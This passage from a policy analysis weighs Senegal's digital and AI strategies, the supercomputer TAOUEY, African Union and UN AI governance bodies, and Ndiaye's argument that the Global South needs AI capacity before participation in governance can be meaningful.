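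Senegal's previous digital plan ran from 2016 to 2025 and had an estimated cost of 1,361 billion CFA francs, or about €2.1 billion. The Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique* puts its completion rate at 19%, with 12% of 69 projects and 36% of 28 reforms carried out. The overall rate seems to be a simple count, since 12% of 69 plus 36% of 28 comes to about 18 items out of 97. A minor reform therefore counts as much as a national fibre network, so the rate is a poor measure of how much of the money the state spent.

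There are two other reasons to be cautious about the rates. In the 2025 slides, they appear beside a reference to the plan's 2020 update, so they may describe the plan's halfway point. They also come from a new government describing its predecessor's work, though one of its checks was quite concrete. The previous team had announced that 34 of 970 administrative procedures were online, and the ministry found that none of the 34 worked digitally from start to finish. That count excluded the tax and customs services and one public school, which had their own digital procedures.

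The government's explanation partly matches Ndiaye's. The government blames weak steering and the lack of a single framework for coordination, monitoring and evaluation, which his proposed institution would supply. It also complains of duplicated spending after a "colossal" investment. So at least part of the problem was uncontrolled spending rather than the lack of a budget.

Senegal already had SENUM SA, so simply creating an institution would not have been enough. According to the slides, the company lacked expertise in project management and system design and needed stronger state backing to impose its plans. Ndiaye was on its board by about 2023, so he has some inside knowledge of these problems and perhaps a small share of the responsibility for them.

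### The New Deal and French funding

President Bassirou Diomaye Faye, who took office in April 2024, launched the New Deal Technologique on 24 February 2025 (Ranjan, 2025, *Senegal Unveils “Technological New Deal” for Digital Sovereignty and Innovation*). The plan has four axes: digital sovereignty, digital public services, the digital economy and African leadership. The government plans 12 programmes and 50 priority projects over ten years. For AI, it promises national rules, computing infrastructure and help in getting research to market, an idea kept from the 2023 strategy. It also plans a central body for cybersecurity and AI.

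Ndiaye leaves out one apparent cause of delay, the change of government. The first objective of the 2023 AI strategy was to serve Sall's development plan, which Faye replaced with his own, Senegal 2050. In a May 2025 editorial in Socialnetlink, Ismaïla Camara called for the AI strategy to be revised to align with the New Deal. An institution with its own mandate might have kept the work going through the transition, but a new president can also close or underfund an institution.

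Some of the strategy went ahead, largely with French money. In May 2024 the embassy launched Sen Hub IA, a programme to support the strategy's first activities. Bécue said that it would train more than 150 university teachers and nearly 200 young graduates and fund about 100 stipends for graduates working on AI prototypes in companies and public bodies. It was also preparing a shared collection of translation data between French and languages such as Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, which a developer adapting an open model would need. The strategy had an effect here because it gave a donor something to fund. But the programme is small, covering less than half of one percent of the target of 90,000 even if every trainee counts towards it.

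Bécue insisted that Senegalese organisations had proposed and approved every activity. If so, the programme meets Ndiaye's condition for sovereignty, that Africans set the priorities. But Bécue was speaking for the funder. The programme also pays to keep AI Hub Senegal running, and the hub's members include the association Ndiaye heads. Organisations in that position may be reluctant to turn down what the embassy likes. The more practical danger is that the activities were due to end in 2026 or 2027, before the period the strategy covers is over. Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025), a project listing by Expertise France, still presented the strategy as aligned with Sall's plan a year after he left office.

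### TAOUEY

Ndiaye coordinated the purchase of TAOUEY for the higher education ministry. In January 2019 the minister, Mary Teuw Niane, announced that Senegal had bought the machine from the French company Atos and that its building in Diamniadio, near Dakar, would be ready in about a week. The government expected to use TAOUEY mainly for work on water, farming and mining.

Four years later, the data strategy still listed making the supercomputer operational and accessible as a future task. The French embassy then started the Go Taouey project with CINERI, the public body in charge of the machine, to bring it into service faster. The project supported calculations by health and environment research teams and opened the computer to start-ups. So TAOUEY was in some use by May 2025, but in an editorial that month Camara was still asking for a supercomputer that functions "at all times".

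Computing centres often replace such machines after five to seven years, so TAOUEY may have sat unused for much of its useful life. There is no evidence that Ndiaye was responsible for running it, which is a different job from buying it. Still, the case complicates his remedy, because TAOUEY had a purchase budget and a public body in charge but took years to come into use. It probably lacked money and staff for daily operation, and researchers with projects ready to run. His checklist would be more useful if it included running costs and a named group of users.

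### Where things stand in late 2026

Money for the New Deal has started to arrive. In September 2025 the Gates Foundation agreed to a partnership worth more than $10 million that included a universal digital identity system, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Gates Foundation commits over $10 million to Senegal's Tech New Deal* (2025). In October 2026 the government and the foundation launched the AI Scaling Hub, a further step from planning towards use. But $10 million is well under 1% of the estimated cost of the previous digital plan.

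The institution seems to be further behind. On 15 October 2026 the president's spokesman, Abdoulaye Tine, asked whether it was time to set up a cross-disciplinary commission on AI to deal with security threats, cyberattacks, personal data and ethics, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The 2023 strategy had provided for a governance body and an ethics committee, and the New Deal for a central body for AI and cybersecurity. One of them may exist on paper, but it can hardly be doing the job if the presidency is still asking whether to set up a commission. The OECD's entry, updated in April 2026, lists no evaluation of the AI strategy. Ndiaye's criticism therefore fits his own country well on the institution and the mandate, but less well on money, since funds exist but come in separate projects, often from abroad.

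The Continental AI Strategy has similar gaps. It calls on the African Union Commission to write a five-year implementation plan, find new sources of finance and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. Ministers therefore adopted the strategy before it had an implementation plan or a budget. There is little public evidence that the plan has been finished.

The largest promises came in a separate declaration on AI, which African governments adopted at a summit in Kigali on 4 April 2025. It provided for an African AI Council and an African AI fund. According to Socialnetlink, the council would coordinate national policies, prepare common African positions for international talks, develop standards and oversee investment in infrastructure. It would be similar to the institution Ndiaye wants, but would cover the whole continent, and its members would include companies, academics and civil society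 as well as governments. Most importantly, the declaration does not bind governments to follow the council's decisions.

The fund was created in 2025, and the declaration sets it at $60 billion. Socialnetlink gives the amount as $60 million in one article and $60 billion in another, and dates the fund's creation to both 2024 and 2025. The $60 billion is a goal for public, private and philanthropic capital combined, equal to about 2% of the continent's annual output. There is little public evidence that the fund had raised or spent any of it by late 2026. A much smaller fund with a manager, a first deposit and rules for choosing projects would do more to answer Ndiaye's criticism.

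## Global South inclusion and the UN's AI bodies

The Continental AI Strategy calls for African participation in global AI governance. When ministers adopted it in July 2024, Ndiaye had already been participating for nine months as a member of the Advisory Body. He argues that the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) needs a place in these discussions, but that a place does little for a country that cannot follow them.

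### The Advisory Body and its report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the High-level Advisory Body on AI twelve months to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. According to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations. Members served in a personal capacity, so Ndiaye did not speak for Senegal. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists at least three other people working in Africa: Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed Farahat. James Manyika of Google was one of the two co-chairs, and Microsoft and OpenAI each had a senior executive among the members.

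Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that Guterres asked the members for recommendations that would let everyone create AI, for the good of all, and leave nobody behind. They published an interim report in December 2023. By Ndiaye's count, they then gathered more than 300 written contributions and more than 100 articles, and held over 40 consultations and 18 sessions with specialists.

The last two figures match the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report lists "more than 250" written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and doesn't mention articles. Ndiaye may have misremembered the 100 individuals as 100 articles, or counted material that the report leaves out. The body's draft slides, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, list over 50 consultations, so the totals probably depend on what counts as a consultation. These discrepancies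 matter little, since the figures show that the members consulted many people but not how much the responses changed the text.

The final report has seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel that reports every year on what AI can do and what the risks are
- a policy dialogue between governments and other groups, twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies compare definitions and look for gaps
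- a network of capacity-building centres that share trainers, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that cannot get these things any other way
- a framework for AI training data, covering where data comes from and how people may use it
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The recommendations are collective. Ndiaye has publicly explained and defended the capacity-building network, but there is no evidence that he proposed it.

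### The missing countries

The report's best-known evidence is a count of which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African Group. Every country in the group of Western states had joined at least one.

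The choice of initiatives makes the gap look somewhat wider than it was. One of the seven is a statement by G7 ministers, which few countries could have joined. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions, and purely regional work such as the African Union's. Still, a fairer sample would probably show the same pattern, because Western countries organised most of the early meetings and invited one another.

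A count of signatures measures only formal representation. On capacity, the report notes that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, though it calls this a rough indicator. The UN also surveyed about 70 experts on what made it harder for poorer countries to use AI for growth and development. Of 13 barriers, they rated poor infrastructure and lack of computing power as the most important, and lack of international governance and standards as the least. The ratings are good evidence for capacity building, but the question was about using AI, so they don't show that a country with more capacity would have more say in AI governance.

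### Ndiaye's argument

Ndiaye starts from the fact that AI has no borders. A company in California or Hangzhou can release a model that people in Dakar use the same day. Senegal can regulate a clinic that uses the model, but it has little control over how the company trained and tested it. He told Socialnetlink that competition between technology companies, or between the leading AI states, should not be allowed to harm Africa, and that some rules therefore have to be continental or global.

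Africans should have a voice in decisions made elsewhere that affect them. Ndiaye told UN News in January 2024 that it was important for Africa to be represented in the Advisory Body, where he had found "no taboo subjects". More broadly, the United Nations warned in a press release on the final report that a few companies could impose the effects of AI on most people without giving them any say.

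He also argues that representation is not enough. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that when all countries meet, some understand what is going on and others "are here but don't understand all the trends", according to a rough transcript, Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity _ India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He made the point more firmly that July in an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), a Chinese institute at Fudan University, as *Meaningful participation requires building AI capacity first* (2026). He said that when countries have very different AI capabilities, "formal participation alone cannot produce a fair dialogue", and that less-resourced countries must first become able to "understand, build and govern AI".

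Suppose governments are negotiating a rule that developers must test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Senegal's delegate could vote for it without realizing that the diagnostic tools in Senegalese clinics might run on smaller models, in which case the rule would do nothing for patients there. Someone in Dakar has to work this out so that the delegate can ask for a different threshold or a separate rule on medical uses. Other governments could still refuse, and more training for Senegalese officials would not necessarily change their minds.

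How much capacity a country needs therefore depends on what it wants to do. A few well-informed officials could have spotted the problem with the threshold. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says not every society needs computer scientists who can build models, but every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do. Ndiaye includes "build" among the abilities countries need. That is a sensible development goal, but requiring it for taking part in negotiations would exclude most countries for decades.

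Ndiaye most likely means that capacity building is the network's first task, and that countries should keep attending meetings in the meantime. The word "first" in the interview's title suggests that they should wait until they are ready, and he does say that a fair dialogue "will only be possible" once more of them have the capacity. But the same month he called the new UN dialogue the best way to bring countries together around one table, and in New Delhi he said the Advisory Body had proposed the network alongside the dialogue.

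### From recommendations to institutions

On 22 September 2024, days after the report came out, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that the Compact incorporated the report's main recommendations, while OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them only as having "provided inspiration". Ndiaye's account is fair for the scientific panel and the dialogue, which the Compact provided for and the General Assembly then set up, but too strong for the fund, since the Compact called only for voluntary ways to finance capacity building. Governments had negotiated most of the text before the final report appeared, so much of the body's influence probably came through its interim report and briefings.

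The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the panel's first report, published in July 2026. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that countries are divided by unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by unequal access to it. This is close to Ndiaye's view, though the panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member, said in New Delhi that he was "pretty sure" the panel had struggled to find enough people from the Global South. If he is right, a shortage of experts limits even formal representation.

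The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Every UN member state could attend, but accounts differ on how many did:

| Source | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, reporting the co-chairs' summary | 163 | over 3,000 |
| EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service | over 170 | over 4,200 |
| Global Network Initiative, reporting a talk by the co-chairs | over 100 | 2,200 |

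The figures come from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs' summary is probably the most reliable source. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if 163 sent delegations, roughly 88 or more of them came from countries that had joined none. The UN had largely closed the gap in formal representation for those two days.

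It is harder to say what the newcomers gained. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the co-chairs' four areas of agreement, which include the point that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". These are the co-chairs' observations and are not binding. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Civil society groups that met in Geneva wanted to know more about how the organisers had set the agenda, and asked for more than symbolic participation.

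### The Capacity-Building Network

The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, or Capacity-Building Network, launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue. It grew out of the Advisory Body's recommendation and the efforts of Saudi Arabia and Kenya, which called on other countries to join them. The Saudi newspaper Okaz credits a research centre in Riyadh, the Saudi data authority and Kenya with starting it. The Indian university IIT Madras hosted early work, and in January 2026 six centres adopted a cooperation framework at a workshop in Dakar.

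CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026) puts the membership at 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations. The German member, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, puts it at more than 20 countries in its announcement (HIIG, 2026). The African Union and institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam signed the framework at the launch. Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago had nominated institutions by February but are not among the signatories CGAIG names. The United States appears on neither the February list nor the list of signatories.

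Members are supposed to pool expertise, computing power, data, models and training. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services it can provide to the others. The centres also plan joint projects in several countries and a blueprint for countries that have no centre yet. Most of this has yet to happen, since HIIG described the network in July as in an early phase, with its structures and rules still being developed.

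A Saudi course for women, which predates the network, is an example of what members could share. Abdurrahman Habib, who represents the Riyadh centre, said in New Delhi that 6,000 women from 86 countries had taken it in a year and that 89% of students finished. More than 300 were Kenyan public servants working in foreign affairs, the kind of people Ndiaye wants better prepared for negotiations. But the course is 26 hours long and leads to a Microsoft certificate. It may help a diplomat follow a discussion but would hardly equip her to check a company's safety claims. It also trains people partly through Microsoft, one of the large companies whose power worries Ndiaye.

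Funding is the weakest part of the plan, and the network has no public budget. Ndiaye told CGAIG that the centres could combine their staff, expertise and local contacts in shared projects, which would help them attract targeted funding. That could work well for IIT Madras, but a country without a centre has little to contribute to such a project, and donors may prefer partners with a track record. The Advisory Body had wanted a global fund to support the network and estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. At the Dialogue, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

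Ndiaye represented Senegal's centre during the preparations. Mehdi Snene, the UN official who moderated the New Delhi panel, called him the host of the Dakar meeting, and CGAIG's interviewer said he had helped coordinate the network. There is no evidence that he runs the network or holds a formal title in it.

### Would capacity bring influence?

The UN cannot make the United States, China or a large company obey it. If the Dialogue decides nothing, a well-prepared delegation gains about as much as an unprepared one. The Advisory Body knew this and proposed light institutions, leaving monitoring and enforcement for a time when the risks might become more acute. Meetings open to all countries can still shape standards and help small countries find allies, but these gains are modest compared with what Ndiaye hopes for.

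Important decisions about AI are also made outside the UN. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. This supports Ndiaye's claim that choices made abroad affect everyone. It also suggests that expertise does not give a country influence over those choices, since Germany belongs to the initiative and has many AI experts.

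Capacity probably brings benefits sooner at home than at the UN. A ministry that can test a medical chatbot can refuse to buy a bad one, regardless of what happens at UN meetings in Geneva. If enough African countries used the same tests, suppliers would have a commercial reason to meet them. Ndiaye wants common validation rules for Africa, and these would support his argument about capacity better than improved preparation for UN meetings does.

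Capacity building also risks becoming a substitute for a say in the rules. Rich countries can offer courses for years while they settle the rules among themselves, and can dismiss a country that disagrees by saying it is not ready yet. Before the Dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments no doubt want the help, but offering training commits a powerful state to much less than limiting its companies would.

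Climate negotiations show that countries can take part without having all the expertise themselves. Small island states knew what they stood to lose but had few climate modellers of their own. They relied on outside scientists for much of the science and helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do some of this work for countries that lack AI experts, but it refuses to make recommendations, so somebody else would have to work out what the evidence implies for, say, Senegal.

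Countries can also build capacity by taking part. Vilas Dhar, another former member of the Advisory Body, told the New Delhi audience that governance is a matter of "muscle memory", which countries develop by negotiating and working together. If he is right, a delegation that stays away until it is ready will take longer to prepare. This is consistent with the milder reading of Ndiaye's argument, but the title of his interview gives the opposite impression.

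The major powers may limit how far any of this goes. The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the Advisory Body had wanted two a year. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' account doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. More capacity in Africa would not remove that obstacle.

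### Ndiaye on China

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Ndiaye called cooperation with China "a great opportunity" for Africa and said that the Global South greatly appreciated China's openness, which he described as a value it shared with the UN. He also spoke favourably of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai. He praised the UN dialogue for bringing countries together to deal with risks and build capacity, and said that WAICO "would be a good way to do so".

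These remarks come from CGAIG's *Senegalese AI Expert* (2026), a short transcript that the institute compiled from coverage by the state-run site China.org.cn. CGAIG hosted the forum where he spoke and is China's member of the Capacity-Building Network. It says it led the planning of the network's interim secretariat and the drafting of its rules. The transcript is good evidence that he praised China, but he may also have had reservations that the editors left out. CGAIG also published the interview on capacity, but the New Delhi transcript independently supports that interview's main point.

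The praise is in tension with his warnings about digital colonization, but he can defend it. He objects to how companies behave, wherever they come from, and many strong Chinese models are open, like those he wants Africans to adapt. A second source of advanced AI also makes African countries less dependent on American companies. He has worked with other foreign funders too, so accepting Chinese help is not unusual for him.

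However, China is one of the two countries where AI is most concentrated, and its companies could displace local products just as American ones could. China's openness may not last, since the specialists noticed a shift towards staged releases under commercial pressure. In 2021, Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei's technical help. The data moved to Senegal, but the country took on a foreign creditor and supplier in the process. Snene argues in CGAIG's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026) that the Global South should be defined by countries' actual AI capabilities. By that standard, China belongs with the United States, and a warning about powerful outsiders should cover both.

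His position is consistent as long as "openness" means models that Africans can run and change for themselves. That defence is much harder to extend to WAICO, an organisation that one of the two leading AI powers proposed and intends to host. Ndiaye wants African countries to set their own priorities, so one would expect him to ask who will choose WAICO's projects and who will keep the data, but he does not do so in his published remarks. African governments seem to have been more cautious than he was. The specialists noted that few of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to create WAICO that month were African.
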